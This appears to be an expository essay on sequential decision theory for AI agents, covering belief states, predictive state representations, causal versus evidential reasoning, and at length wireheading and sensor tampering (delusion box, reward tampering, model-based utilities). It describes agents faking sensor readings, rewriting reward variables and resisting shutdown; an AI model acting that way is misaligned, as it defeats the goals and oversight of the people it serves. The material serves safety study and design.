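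The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's presuppositions. It is easy to find cases where looking does harm because a condition of the theorem fails. For example, someone choosing a detective novel would choose worse after reading the last page of each, even with no penalty for looking. Reading the ending changes how enjoyable the novel will be, which the theorem's conditions rule out, so the case does not refute the inequality. Anyone assuming that an agent will want to look should first check that the conditions hold.

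### Belief states

Many branches of the tree are duplicates for planning. For example, a wet and a dry reading from an undisturbed pot cancel out in either order. If the robot waits through ten readings with independent errors, there are 1,024 possible records but only 11 possible probabilities, because only the number of wet readings matters.

A planner can exploit this by replacing the history with the belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues call it a sufficient statistic: given a correctly computed belief state, the rest of the record adds no information about the current state of the world. In the plant example, the belief state is the probability b that the plant is watered. Waiting in the last round scores b. Pouring again scores b + 0.8 × (1 − b) − 0.1, which simplifies to 0.7 + 0.2b. The value of being in belief state b is the higher of the two:

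V(b) = maximum of b and 0.7 + 0.2b

The lines cross at b = 0.875. The robot should therefore pour again if b is below that value and wait if it is above, and this rule replaces every branch in the table.

Knowing only the most likely state wouldn't be enough to choose an action. The plant is most likely watered at both b = 0.80 and b = 0.973, but the robot should pour again at 0.80 and wait at 0.973.

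The graph of V(b) is two straight segments that meet at b = 0.875, where the slope increases. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the value function has this kind of shape for any finite number of steps. The value of each plan is linear in the belief state, so choosing the best plan at each belief state gives a convex surface made of flat pieces. Convexity also explains the value of looking. The first reading moves the robot's belief from b = 0.8 to either 0.973 or 0.308, which average to 0.8 when weighted by their probabilities. Because V is convex, its average over the two new beliefs is at least its value at the old one, and here it is 0.918 compared with 0.86.

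Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this scheme looks strange, since it appears to reward the agent merely for believing it is in a good state. They answer that a belief state computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities of the states, so the expected reward is also correct.

Belief states can also be very large. A world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion states, and a full belief state needs a probability for each. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller say that computing or representing a full belief state is intractable for large problems, and they use approximate ones.

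### Predictions in place of hidden states

A planner can also summarise the history without using hidden states. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) replaces the belief state with a short list of predictions about future observations. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "pour, wet, wait, wet", and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation, or PSR, is a set of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate the prediction for every other test.

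One example is a system with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random, or leaves it where it is if it tries to move off the end. The action "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The agent observes 1 if it resets when the system is already at the right-hand end, and 0 otherwise. The probability of seeing a 1 on a reset therefore depends on how many floats there have been since the last one. It is 1 after none, 0.5 after one or two, and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. No fixed number of recent observations is enough to predict this, because the last reset may have come before them. Two predictions are enough: the probability of a 1 if the agent resets now, and the probability of a 1 if it floats once and then resets.

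Updating those two numbers requires a non-linear rule. Littman and colleagues mostly study linear PSRs, in which every prediction is a weighted sum of those on the list. For this example, their procedure finds five tests. They prove that a linear PSR never needs more tests than the smallest POMDP has states. Since a test refers only to actions and observations, the agent can try it and compare the result with the prediction. They hoped this would make PSRs easier to learn, but left demonstrating it to later work.

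The 2001 paper covers prediction but not reward. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows that this omission matters for planning. In one example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells. It earns a reward for picking up a load at one end, if it isn't already carrying one, and another for dropping the load at the other end. It can observe whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying a load.

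The corridor has ten states because the agent can be at any of five positions, with or without a load. Carrying a load doesn't affect any future observation, so the PSR has only five tests and treats the loaded and unloaded states at each position as the same. The closest linear approximation to the reward gives 0.5 for being at either end, loaded or not, and the best plan under that approximation is to walk to one end and stay there. In simulation, this plan earned 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for moving at random.

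The agent can tell whether it has a load from the last end it visited, which is in its history. The PSR discards that information because it doesn't help predict observations. The plant robot would have the same problem if the owner removed the sensor after the first reading. No later observation would depend on the plant, so a predictive state would no longer distinguish "pour, wet" from "pour, dry", and the robot would lose the 0.058 that the reading was worth.

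Baisero and Amato give an exact condition for avoiding this in linear PSRs. For each action, the list of rewards it would earn in each hidden state must be a weighted sum of the lists that give each test's probability in each hidden state. Of the 63 standard problems they checked, 8 failed the condition. They could solve 6 of those 8, and in 5 of the 6 the PSR's plan did worse than the best policy. Their remedy adds predictions of expected reward to the predictions of observations, and it matched the best policy's score in all 6. But they construct it from a known POMDP and leave learning it from experience to later work.

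A belief state contains everything about the present that matters for the future, but it can omit facts about the past that a utility function depends on. Suppose the owner wants a plant that has never spent a night dry. Two histories could both end with b = 0.98 but give very different probabilities that the plant was dry on Monday night. The designer can fix this by adding "has already spent a night dry" to the hidden state. In general, a summary suffices if it determines the probabilities of future observations and the expected final score of every possible continuation. If a history utility can assign any number to any record, there may be no such summary shorter than the whole history.

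### Predicting one's own later actions

The expectimax formula takes a maximum in later rounds as well as the present one. The score of 0.762 after a dry reading depends on the robot pouring again. AIXI likewise evaluates its current action on the assumption that it will keep maximising for its whole future.

In Dewey's 2011 formula, the agent maximises only over its next action. It then averages over everything that follows, including its own later actions, which it predicts by induction from the record.

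The two methods can disagree in the plant example. Suppose that, in the robot's record, it has always waited after a wet reading but has poured again after only half of its dry ones, perhaps because it used to run on worse software. It can also set a timer now that will pour twice whatever the reading, for a score of 0.86. An expectimax planner leaves the timer off and expects 0.918. A planner that predicts its own actions from the record expects 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × (0.5 × 0.762 + 0.5 × 0.308) = 0.859 without the timer, so it sets the timer. The reading is worthless to this second planner because it doesn't expect to use it well, which breaks a condition of Good's theorem.

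The robot's prediction about itself is also wrong, because if it left the timer off and saw a dry reading, it would maximise again and pour. A few such cases would correct the prediction, but a robot that always sets the timer never sees one. If someone is about to install worse software, the expectimax planner makes the opposite mistake, because it assumes a sensible second choice that the robot won't make.

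*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a full theory based on self-prediction. Its agents' hypotheses describe a "universe" that includes the agent, whereas AIXI's describe only the environment. Each agent therefore predicts its own actions along with its observations. The main motivation is the problem of several learning agents all trying to predict one another, where an agent's own action can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

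Meulemans and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of a program. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent will defect if it treats its choice as independent of its twin's. An agent that predicts itself and its twin together can conclude that if it cooperates, its twin will too. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a form of equilibrium in which each plays a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour correlates with that of others. The proof requires the agents' initial hypotheses to include the true universe.

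### Two meanings of "given this action"

The "given" in P(x | h, a) can mean "if the agent were made to do a" or "on learning that the agent does a". Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write out both for an agent that acts and observes repeatedly in a world with a hidden state s:

causal: sum over s of P(s | h) P(x | s, h, a)

evidential: sum over s of P(s | h, a) P(x | s, h, a)

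The formulas differ only in whether the agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state s based on its own action. They give the same result for an isolated agent like Hay's, because its action depends only on its program and the history and so provides no new evidence about s.

The evidential and causal readings give different values if the hidden state is linked to the agent's choice. Newcomb's problem is the standard example. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. On the evidential reading, taking only the opaque box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.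 On the causal reading, the contents are already fixed, so taking only the opaque box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000, and the agent takes both.

Everitt and colleagues found that the evidential reading has two versions once an agent makes a series of choices. The agent can treat only its next action as evidence, or its whole future policy. The causal reading has only one version, because on that reading future actions provide no evidence. They programmed an agent for each of the three versions and compared the agents' choices in five problems.

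| Problem | Evidential, next action | Evidential, whole policy | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | one box | both boxes |
| The agent can first pay for a contract that penalises taking both | no contract, one box | no contract, one box | contract, one box |
| The agent can first look inside the opaque box | doesn't look, one box | doesn't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
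| A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent can pet a kitten | doesn't pet | doesn't pet | pets |
| The agent can first pay a doctor to find and remove the parasite | doctor, doesn't pet | no doctor, doesn't pet | doctor, pets |

The evidential agents turn down a free look into the box. They know they would take both boxes after seeing the contents, so by looking they would lose good evidence that the million is there. Good's proof doesn't apply to them because it assumes that the probability of each result of looking is the same whichever action follows, whereas for these agents the action is evidence about the result.

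In the doctor case, an agent using the whole-policy version takes its plan never to pet a kitten as evidence that it doesn't have the parasite, and so saves the doctor's fee. Everitt and colleagues judge the agents by how much utility they end up with. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer, because the causal agent does worse in the Newcomb problems and the evidential agents do worse in the kitten problems. This result is a reason for caution about self-predicting agents, which Meulemans and colleagues say reason evidentially.

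The choice between the readings also affects what an observation model must contain. Everitt and colleagues point out that two models can assign the same probabilities to every sequence of actions and observations while dividing the uncertainty differently between the hidden state and chance. The evidential agents behave identically under both models, but the causal agent may not. A record of what an agent did and saw is therefore not enough to determine what a causal agent should do, unless something else, such as choosing some of the actions at random, rules out a hidden influence on the actions. Work on predictive states usually includes the causal reading in its definitions. For example, *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) specifies that the actions in a test are interventions, not observations.

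### Planners that predict less

The planning rule for the plant needs only one number, b. But a full observation model for a robot with a camera must also predict how the wallpaper looks, and the planner must average over every detail of that prediction. This is the main practical objection to such models.

Sutton (2000) argued that predictions can leave out detail and still be useful for planning. Suppose a traveller knows that a bus will come within the hour. A model could predict the chance of a bus in each ten-minute slot, but it would have to raise that chance as the hour passes without one, from 1/6 to 1/5 and eventually to 1. If it gave every slot an independent 1/6 chance, it would imply a (5/6)^6, or 33%, chance of no bus at all. Sutton's alternative is to predict only that the bus will have come by the end of the hour. This is simpler, it is enough for planning the trip home, and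 the traveller can still test it by waiting at the stop. So a model can drop most of the observations and still have its predictions corrected by experience, which is the advantage Hay claimed for predicting observations.

DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, plans its moves in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games with a learned model that predicts rewards, the value of positions and its own choice of moves. The model is not trained to reconstruct the board or the screen. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, predicts learned features of video instead of pixels, and Meta used a version trained on robot recordings to plan the movements of a robot arm. Both systems still take observations as input, so changing what the model has to predict does not determine what the agent can know.

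A model that keeps only what matters for one utility function can merge situations that another utility function would separate, as the PSR did with the loaded and unloaded corridor. If the plant's owner later decides that she cares about the wallpaper, a robot that has learned to track only b will have to start again, whereas a full observation model would still be useful. Feature prediction has the further problem that a feature that never changes is perfectly predictable but gives the planner no information, so designers need some way to stop the training from settling on one.

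Predicting only value has a more basic problem when an agent is meant to care about outcomes it can't observe. MuZero can learn values because the game provides the score. The robot can't observe whether the plant is actually watered, so someone has to supply the scores it learns from. If they come from the sensor, the robot learns to value wet readings. Using the derived utility instead means first working out P(e | h), which requires a model of how readings depend on the plant. Predicting only value is therefore most attractive where the reward is what the designer wants, as in a board game. For the plant, a sensible compromise is to predict the sensor readings in full and ignore the wallpaper.

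## When does an agent gain by tampering with its own inputs?

The cruder plant robot from earlier scores every wet reading 1 and every dry reading 0, so pouring has an expected score of 0.74. Suppose it can also bridge the sensor's contacts with a wire, which makes the sensor read wet every time. Bridging the contacts has an expected score of 1, so the robot does that instead of pouring, and the plant stays dry.

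This is input tampering: the observations change but the outcomes they are supposed to indicate do not. For an agent whose utility u is a fixed function of its observations, tampering has to pass the same test as any other plan:

sum over h of P(h | tampering) u(h) > sum over h of P(h | best honest policy) u(h)

An agent gains by tampering when this raises the score of its expected observations by more than doing the task would. If the wire produced a wet reading only 70% of the time, the robot would pour instead. It would also pour if it had never learned that wires affect readings, because the formula uses the agent's own probabilities.

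### Reward signal, sensors and beliefs

An agent can tamper at several points between the world and its score. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a hypothetical automated system administrator that finds a variable in memory that tracks its reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the system so that nothing can lower it. Many researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. The agent could also rewrite the program that calculates the reward, with a more lasting effect. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a less direct route, "feedback tampering", in which the agent influences how people train or update that program.

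An agent can also tamper with its inputs earlier, at the sensors. Everitt and Hutter's examples include a surveillance agent, rewarded for low crime, that short-circuits its cameras so it sees no crime. A cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing dirt can get a similar result by pointing its working sensors at a clean patch of floor.

Which of these kinds of tampering benefits an agent depends on how the agent calculates its score. An agent that adds up the rewards it expects to receive can gain from any of them. Everitt and Hutter compare it with an agent that predicts its future observations and scores them with its current reward function. This second agent gains nothing by changing a future reward variable or reward function, since neither enters its calculation. But it still gains from a black camera picture if its current reward function scores black pictures highly.

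An agent scored only on its observations gains nothing by editing its own beliefs. Suppose the robot could edit its memory so that it became certain the plant was watered. It would evaluate that edit with its current model, which predicts that the sensor will keep reading dry. The edit would probably also make it plan worse afterwards. An agent can gain from such an edit if its score depends on its beliefs, for example if it gets a point whenever it is 99% sure the plant is watered.

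### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put tampering with observations into a formal model. They split the agent's environment into an inner environment, which contains everything the designer cares about, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. If the inner environment sends out y at step t, the agent receives

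x = d(y)

where d is a program that the agent chooses. Each action therefore has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At the start, d passes every observation through unchanged. The agent can replace it with any other program, such as "whatever arrives, report wet", and the inner environment can't read which program is running.

The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to give the box's existence a high enough probability for their arguments to hold. They intend the box to stand for any shortcut a real agent might use to control its own input, including reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

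*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the idea to reward alone. A principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the state of the world and issues an "inner reward". The agent receives only a possibly distorted version of this reward, and the distortion depends on the state. The agent therefore tampers by bringing about a state in which the distortion is favourable, rather than by writing a program.

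### Four agents with access to the box

Ring and Orseau give the box to four agents that all plan like AIXI. The agents differ only in their utility functions and in how much weight they give each future step.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight of future steps | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | The reward in its latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Equal for a fixed number of steps | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
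| Goal-seeker | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once | Halves with each step | Produces the shortest string of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeker | 1 if it predicted the observation correctly | Equal for a fixed number of steps | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeker | Minus the total weight of the hypotheses that still fit its record | Only one distant step counts | Doesn't use it consistently |

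The reward-seeker has to weigh its doubts about whether the box exists. Let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P(box exists) × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most

P(box exists) × r + (1 − P(box exists)) × 1

Using the box is better once P(box exists) exceeds this sum, which rearranges to

P(box exists) > 1 / (2 − r)

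The threshold is two thirds when r = 0.5 and rises to 0.91 when r = 0.9, because an agent that already does well without tampering has less to gain from it.

These bounds assume that if there is no box, honest work earns the maximum reward and an attempt to use a box earns nothing. These are the least favourable assumptions for using the box. If honest work instead earned r whether or not the box existed, the agent would use the box as soon as P(box exists) exceeded r. In the example, this would lower the threshold from two thirds to one half. Ring and Orseau therefore say that the agent uses the box "no later than" their threshold.

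An agent that can test for a box needs much less confidence that the box exists. Suppose it has 100 steps left, earns 0.5 per step honestly, and would lose one step's reward by trying a box that isn't there. If p is the probability that the box exists, trying once and then continuing with whatever works has an expected total of 100p + 49.5(1 − p). Honest work alone totals 50, so testing raises the expected total if p is above about 1%.

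*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent whose operator enters its rewards by hand. The agent may be unsure whether its reward is whatever gets entered or how satisfied the operator is. A standard Bayesian agent benefits from a wireheading experiment, because the result shows which of these models is right. The paper instead proposes an agent that judges each plan by its worst result under the models it finds sufficiently plausible. If those include the model where reward is the operator's satisfaction, wireheading scores poorly and the agent has no reason to run the experiment.

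The goal-seeker's threshold depends on time. Suppose the shortest string of observations that meets its goal has n observations, and an honest plan takes l steps. With the weight halving at each step, faking the string is worth at least P(box exists) × 2^−n, and the honest plan is worth at most 2^−l. So the agent uses the box once

P(box exists) > 2^(n − l)

If the goal is three wet readings in a row and the honest plan takes ten steps, the threshold is 2^−7, or less than 1%. If the honest plan also takes three steps, the threshold is 1, and by this argument the agent has no reason to fake the readings. The agent is therefore most tempted to fake hard goals, though the effect is this large partly because the weight halves at each step. If the weight fell by 10% a step instead, the threshold for the ten-step plan would be 0.48.

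The prediction-seeker uses the box because the world is hard to predict. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight of hypotheses, so the predictor makes about log2(1/w) errors in learning an environment that starts with weight w. Suppose the environments containing a box have a combined weight of 1/8, and the true one has a weight of 2^−1000. The agent then makes about three errors before concluding that there is a box, but would make about a thousand before learning everything else about its surroundings. Once it favours the box hypothesis, it can program the box to output "wet" forever and never make another error.

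The knowledge-seeker's goal is to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. If it always has the box print "wet", the readings can't rule out any environment that contains a box, so the total weight of the remaining hypotheses never falls below the combined weight of those environments. Observations from the inner environment can rule out some of them. The agent therefore has a reason to let those observations through, though it might still use the box occasionally.

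Ring and Orseau call these results "statements", support them with "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. The gap between argument and proof is clearest for the knowledge-seeker, because their argument covers only a version that already knows the true environment. They expect the learning version to behave similarly but don't show that it does. The arguments for the other three agents are simple enough to convince without a full proof, assuming the agent comes to believe in the box.

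They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general artificial agent. That conclusion is much weaker than the analysis behind it. A knowledge-seeker leaves its sensors alone, but it has no reason to water the plant and might dig it up to inspect the roots. It also models its environment as a deterministic program, so it would treat a stream of coin tosses as an endless supply of new knowledge.

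The reward-seeker has to overwrite only the reward, so it can use the box and still see the camera picture. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker generally have to replace their observations, so they cannot see the danger if something in the environment can alter their code.

### Reward maximisers and human goals

Dewey reached a similar conclusion about reward maximisers without a delusion box. Satisfying human goals doesn't produce rewards unless someone arranges it, for example by building a machine that rewards the agent whenever it wins at chess. The agent then tries to win, but only as a means to the reward. The agent can also act on the machine, and if it could get more rewards by separating them from the chess games, it would have a reason to do so. The same applies to any human goal that people attach to the rewards, and Dewey concluded that such agents will often work at cross-purposes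 to humans.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the agent to a grizzly bear that realises it can take the fish. It calls tampering the only rational solution for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. It also argues that the agent would try to stop people from switching it off or undoing the tampering, because it maximises all its future rewards, not just the next one.

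The weak point in both arguments is the premise that the agent maximises reward. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that an agent trained by reinforcement learning often doesn't adopt the reward as its effective utility function, especially when its environment differs from the one it was trained in. A robot rewarded for watering plants may just have acquired a habit of watering plants. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that this can happen in simple agents, but expects smarter ones to recognise and pursue the reward itself. Dewey's argument is sound for AIXI and any other planner that chooses actions by predicted reward. For trained systems, it shows what would happen if training produced such a planner, but whether training does so is an empirical question.

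### When tampering is certain to work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a result for the case in which the agent has no doubts about the box. Their agent acts in a POMDP and receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on its observation. Task actions can affect the observation only by changing the state of the world. A wireheading action affects the observation directly. The proof makes three assumptions:

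- The wireheading action always produces an expected reward of 1.
- No task action produces an expected reward above some limit c, which is less than 1.
- The wireheading action is available in every state.

Rewards one step later count for γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. An agent that always wireheads therefore collects 1 + γ + γ² + ..., which adds up to 1 / (1 − γ). This is the most that any policy could collect. If the agent instead takes one task action and then behaves as well as it can, it gets at most c + γ / (1 − γ). The difference is at least

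1 / (1 − γ) − c − γ / (1 − γ) = 1 − c

which is greater than 0. With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.8, constant wireheading is worth 10, and starting with a task action is worth at most 9.8. This is their Lemma 1: in every state, wireheading is strictly better than any task action.

The lemma is a special case of the general condition, with the uncertainty and drawbacks of tampering removed. It has no threshold like Ring and Orseau's because the agent knows that tampering works. It also depends heavily on the assumption that wireheading is always available, which means that tampering now can't reduce the agent's later reward. Suppose instead that the wire gave the plant robot one perfect reading and then burned out the sensor, leaving it with no further reward. Tampering would be worth 1, while honest work at 0.8 per step would be worth 8.

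Africa and Ting apply the lemma to a language model that writes an answer and then grades it, with the grade serving as the reward. A grade of 1 gives more reward than any lower grade, however good or bad the answer is. The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades, which they went on to test. It doesn't by itself predict worse answers, because a good answer and a nonsensical one get the same reward if the model gives both a 1.

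The lemma and the general condition both describe the best policy for a given score, but training may find a different one. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), trained agents tampered even though solving the task would have scored higher.

### Preferences over observations in active inference

Active inference replaces rewards with a preference distribution, which gives high probability to whatever the agent is supposed to bring about. As Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) note in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, researchers who put such agents into standard reinforcement-learning tasks commonly treat the reward signal as the observation the agent prefers. In those tasks, the agent has much the same incentive to tamper with its inputs as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker.

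The problem doesn't depend on rewards, though. Levine writes the quantity that the agent tries to minimise, called expected free energy, as

sum over steps of E[−log g(x)] − sum over steps of I(s; x)

Here g(x) is the probability of observation x under the preference distribution, so the first sum is low when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The mutual information I(s; x) is how much the agent expects observation x to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state s.

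Levine points out that minimising the first sum alone is the same as maximising expected utility, with a utility of log g(x) at each step. This utility depends only on observations, so the general condition applies. His example is a creature that prefers a body temperature of 37°C and puts on a coat when it feels cold. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) distinguishes the sensation of warmth (an observation) from the temperature of the heat source (a hidden state). If the creature's preferences are over the sensation and it can warm the receptor directly, it doesn't need the coat to minimise the first sum.

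Proponents have long dealt with a related objection, the dark room problem. It seems that an agent trying to avoid prediction errors should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Sun and Firestone revived this objection, and *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) replies that an agent minimising expected free energy over a long period will leave the room. Leaving may raise its prediction error for a while, but it also brings information. Levine gives this answer too, and adds a simpler one, that the agent prefers other observations to darkness.

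The simpler answer fails against a delusion box, because the box can supply exactly the observations that the agent prefers. The information term still counts against tampering, since a sensor that always reads wet provides no information about the plant. Whether that is enough to prevent tampering depends on how strong the agent's preferences are.

Suppose the plant robot gives a wet reading a preferred probability of 0.9. Using natural logarithms, the expected free energy for its first step is

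| | Preference term | Information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour | 0.677 | 0.248 | 0.429 |
| Fit the wire | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |

Lower is better, so the robot fits the wire. If the preferred probability of a wet reading is only 0.6, pouring comes to 0.368 and fitting the wire to 0.511, so the robot pours. The two options are equal when that probability is about 0.72.

The protection also weakens as the robot learns. Suppose the robot with the weaker preference pours and gets a wet reading. It is now 97% sure that the plant is watered, so the information value of the next untampered reading falls from 0.248 to 0.045. Waiting for that reading now scores 0.515, slightly worse than the wire, which still scores 0.511. The information term can therefore delay tampering, but it doesn't remove the incentive to tamper.

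*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) argues that expected free energy makes agents cautious, because they avoid results that their preferences assign a low probability. This caution doesn't protect against tampering if the preferences are over observations, since a faked wet reading is then a highly preferred result.

Another reply appeals to evolution. The LessWrong post *irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking* asks what would stop an agent that wants paperclips from connecting its sensors to a simple simulator of paperclips. It considers the answer that evolution gave organisms preferences that keep them alive, but finds this inadequate because people are often unsure what they want. A commenter replied that only the deepest preferences, such as those for body temperature, need to be fixed. Selection helps explain why animals rarely fake such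 signals to the point of death, since those that did would leave fewer descendants. That explanation doesn't cover a newly designed robot, which may not have undergone any selection against tampering with its sensors.

The most promising reply is to place the preferences on states instead of observations. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) describes agents as minimising risk and ambiguity about states of the world. A robot that prefers the state "plant watered" gains nothing from the wire if its model correctly predicts that the wire will leave the plant dry. The agent's utility then no longer depends only on observations, but whether it gains by tampering depends on its model. Torresan and colleagues note that minimising the gap between predicted and preferred states achieves the goal only to the extent that the agent's beliefs reflect how the environment behaves.

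## When does reasoning about outcomes remove the incentive to tamper?

Dewey's agents, like the robot that fitted the wire and left its plant dry, score only their histories. But Dewey argued that a properly designed agent of this kind would leave its sensors alone. If the agent tampers with them, evidence of the tampering appears in its history. A utility function that accounts for the sensors' reliability then gives less weight to the later observations, so tampering doesn't lead to histories with a high expected score.

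In the plant robot's case, the history includes "fit the wire" as well as every wet reading that follows, so the score can take both into account. Whether it does depends on what "properly designed" covers. A rule that gives 1 for each wet reading is also a history utility, but it gives the same score whether or not the robot fitted the wire. The derived utility takes the wire into account because it scores a history by the probability of each outcome given everything in that history.

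### The general proof

The expected derived utility of any policy equals its expected outcome utility. Applying this to a policy that tampers and one that doesn't, and subtracting, gives

E[u | tamper] − E[u | honest] = E[U | tamper] − E[U | honest]

Tampering therefore raises the expected score only if it raises the expected outcome utility by the same amount. The same is true of a single action partway through a history, if the agent compares actions by the best policies that can follow them. The proof doesn't involve sensors, so it applies to wires, Ring and Orseau's delusion box, and tricks the designer hasn't thought of.

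The agent may still interfere with a sensor for other reasons. Suppose the plant robot's sensor and pump share a weak battery, and disconnecting the sensor raises the chance of a successful pour from 0.8 to 0.9. A robot with one pour left will disconnect the sensor, which is what an owner who cares only about the plant should want. If she also wanted the readings for herself, U is missing the value she places on them.

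Everitt and Hutter prove the same equality using the true probabilities, and extend it to agents whose score isn't exactly the derived utility. For each history, they take the absolute difference between the agent's score and the derived utility. They then average this difference over the histories that the agent's own policy produces, and call the result misalignment. They show that

expected outcome utility ≥ expected score − misalignment

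(They rescale both functions before comparing them, but the inequality also holds without rescaling.) A high expected score therefore guarantees a good result only if the score is accurate for the histories the agent chooses to bring about.

### Spraying the sensor

Suppose the robot can spray water at the sensor instead of pouring it on the soil. The sensor then always reads wet, and one time in ten enough water runs down to the roots to water the plant. The table compares three robots that score a single round in different ways.

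| How the robot scores the round | Expected score for pouring | Expected score for spraying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a wet reading, 0 for a dry one | 0.74 | 1 | Spray |
| 0.973 for a wet reading, 0.308 for a dry one, whatever it did | 0.80 | 0.973 | Spray |
| The probability that the plant is watered, given the action and the reading | 0.80 | 0.10 | Pour |

The second robot does reason about the plant, but it uses the same two probabilities after a spray as after a pour, and they are correct only after a pour. Its misalignment in Everitt and Hutter's sense is zero if it pours and 0.873 if it sprays, so a designer who tested the scores only on a robot that pours would find no error.

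The third robot knows exactly what spraying does. An evaluator, meaning the part of the robot that assigns the score, might be less sure. Suppose that after a spray and a wet reading, it gives weight w to the reading being as good as one after a pour, and weight 1 − w to the reading being worthless. The history then scores

0.973w + 0.1(1 − w)

This exceeds the 0.80 for pouring once w is above 0.7 / 0.873, or about 0.80. The robot will therefore pour if the evaluator assigns at least a one-in-five chance to the reading being worthless. The evaluator needs to be more suspicious when the honest task is harder. For example, if pouring worked only half the time, the threshold for w would fall to 0.5.

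### Hibbard's two-step utility

Hibbard proposed a design of this kind in response to the delusion box. The agent learns a model of its environment from its history, then calculates utility from the states in that model. The model is a finite program with some randomness in it, such as a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others from one step to the next. In the first step, the agent picks the model q that maximises

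P(h | q) ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in the history h in response to the recorded actions, and ρ(q) is the model's prior weight, which halves with each extra bit of program length. In the second step, the agent averages over the possible histories z of the model's internal states:

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

The function u_q scores the history and the internal states together. The result is a derived utility, which the agent calculates from its single best model rather than from all the models it considers possible. Hibbard points out that a single random program can describe a random world, while deterministic programs would need a probability distribution.

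Using a single model can lead to bad choices when the agent is unsure which model is right. Suppose the plant robot gives a 60% chance to a model in which spraying always waters the plant, and 40% to one in which spraying waters it one time in ten. Averaging over the two gives spraying an expected score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, so the robot should pour. Hibbard's rule keeps only the first model, which gives spraying a score of 1, so his robot would spray.

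The designer describes what matters in advance, and the agent looks for something in its learned model that fits the description. The agent can't calculate the model-based utility until it has learned a model, so Hibbard first gives it a training utility function that motivates it to learn, then switches to the model-based one after some step M. The agent could choose M by checking how well its model predicts, and it could occasionally return to the training function to keep learning.

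### An agent that leaves its sensors alone

Hibbard's first example is a world of three hidden variables, s, r and v, each of which is true or false. The agent can't affect them. At every step:

- s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value instead.
- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.

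As long as the 1% event doesn't happen, the variables either go through a cycle of seven combinations or all stay false.

The agent has two readings, o and p, and four switches, a, b, c and d. Normally o shows s and p shows v, while no reading shows r. When b is on, o and p instead show the settings of c and d respectively, so b, c and d together work as a delusion box. Switch a has no effect on the world. The agent scores 1 when the setting of a matches r, and 0 otherwise.

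The agent has to work out that r exists. The readings follow a seven-step cycle, and two hidden true-or-false variables couldn't track the position in it because they have only four combinations. If the agent turns b on for a few steps and then off again, the readings usually continue from where the cycle would have been by then, so the position must be stored somewhere other than in the readings. Hibbard wrote a program that tried 729 simple sets of rules for three variables, each with both starting values of r, and only the true rules matched the cycle. He argues that an agent with enough training is very likely to learn the right model, but concedes that coincidences could lead it to a wrong one, such as one in which s depends on a.

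Hibbard's proof assumes that the agent has the right model. Given its history, the agent's expected score is the probability that r is true if it turns a on, or that r is false if it leaves a off. It picks the more probable value, so it expects a score of 0.5 if it has no idea about r and 1 if it is certain. Turning b on would hide s and v. The model predicts that this would make the agent's later estimates of r less accurate and lower its scores, so the agent leaves b off.

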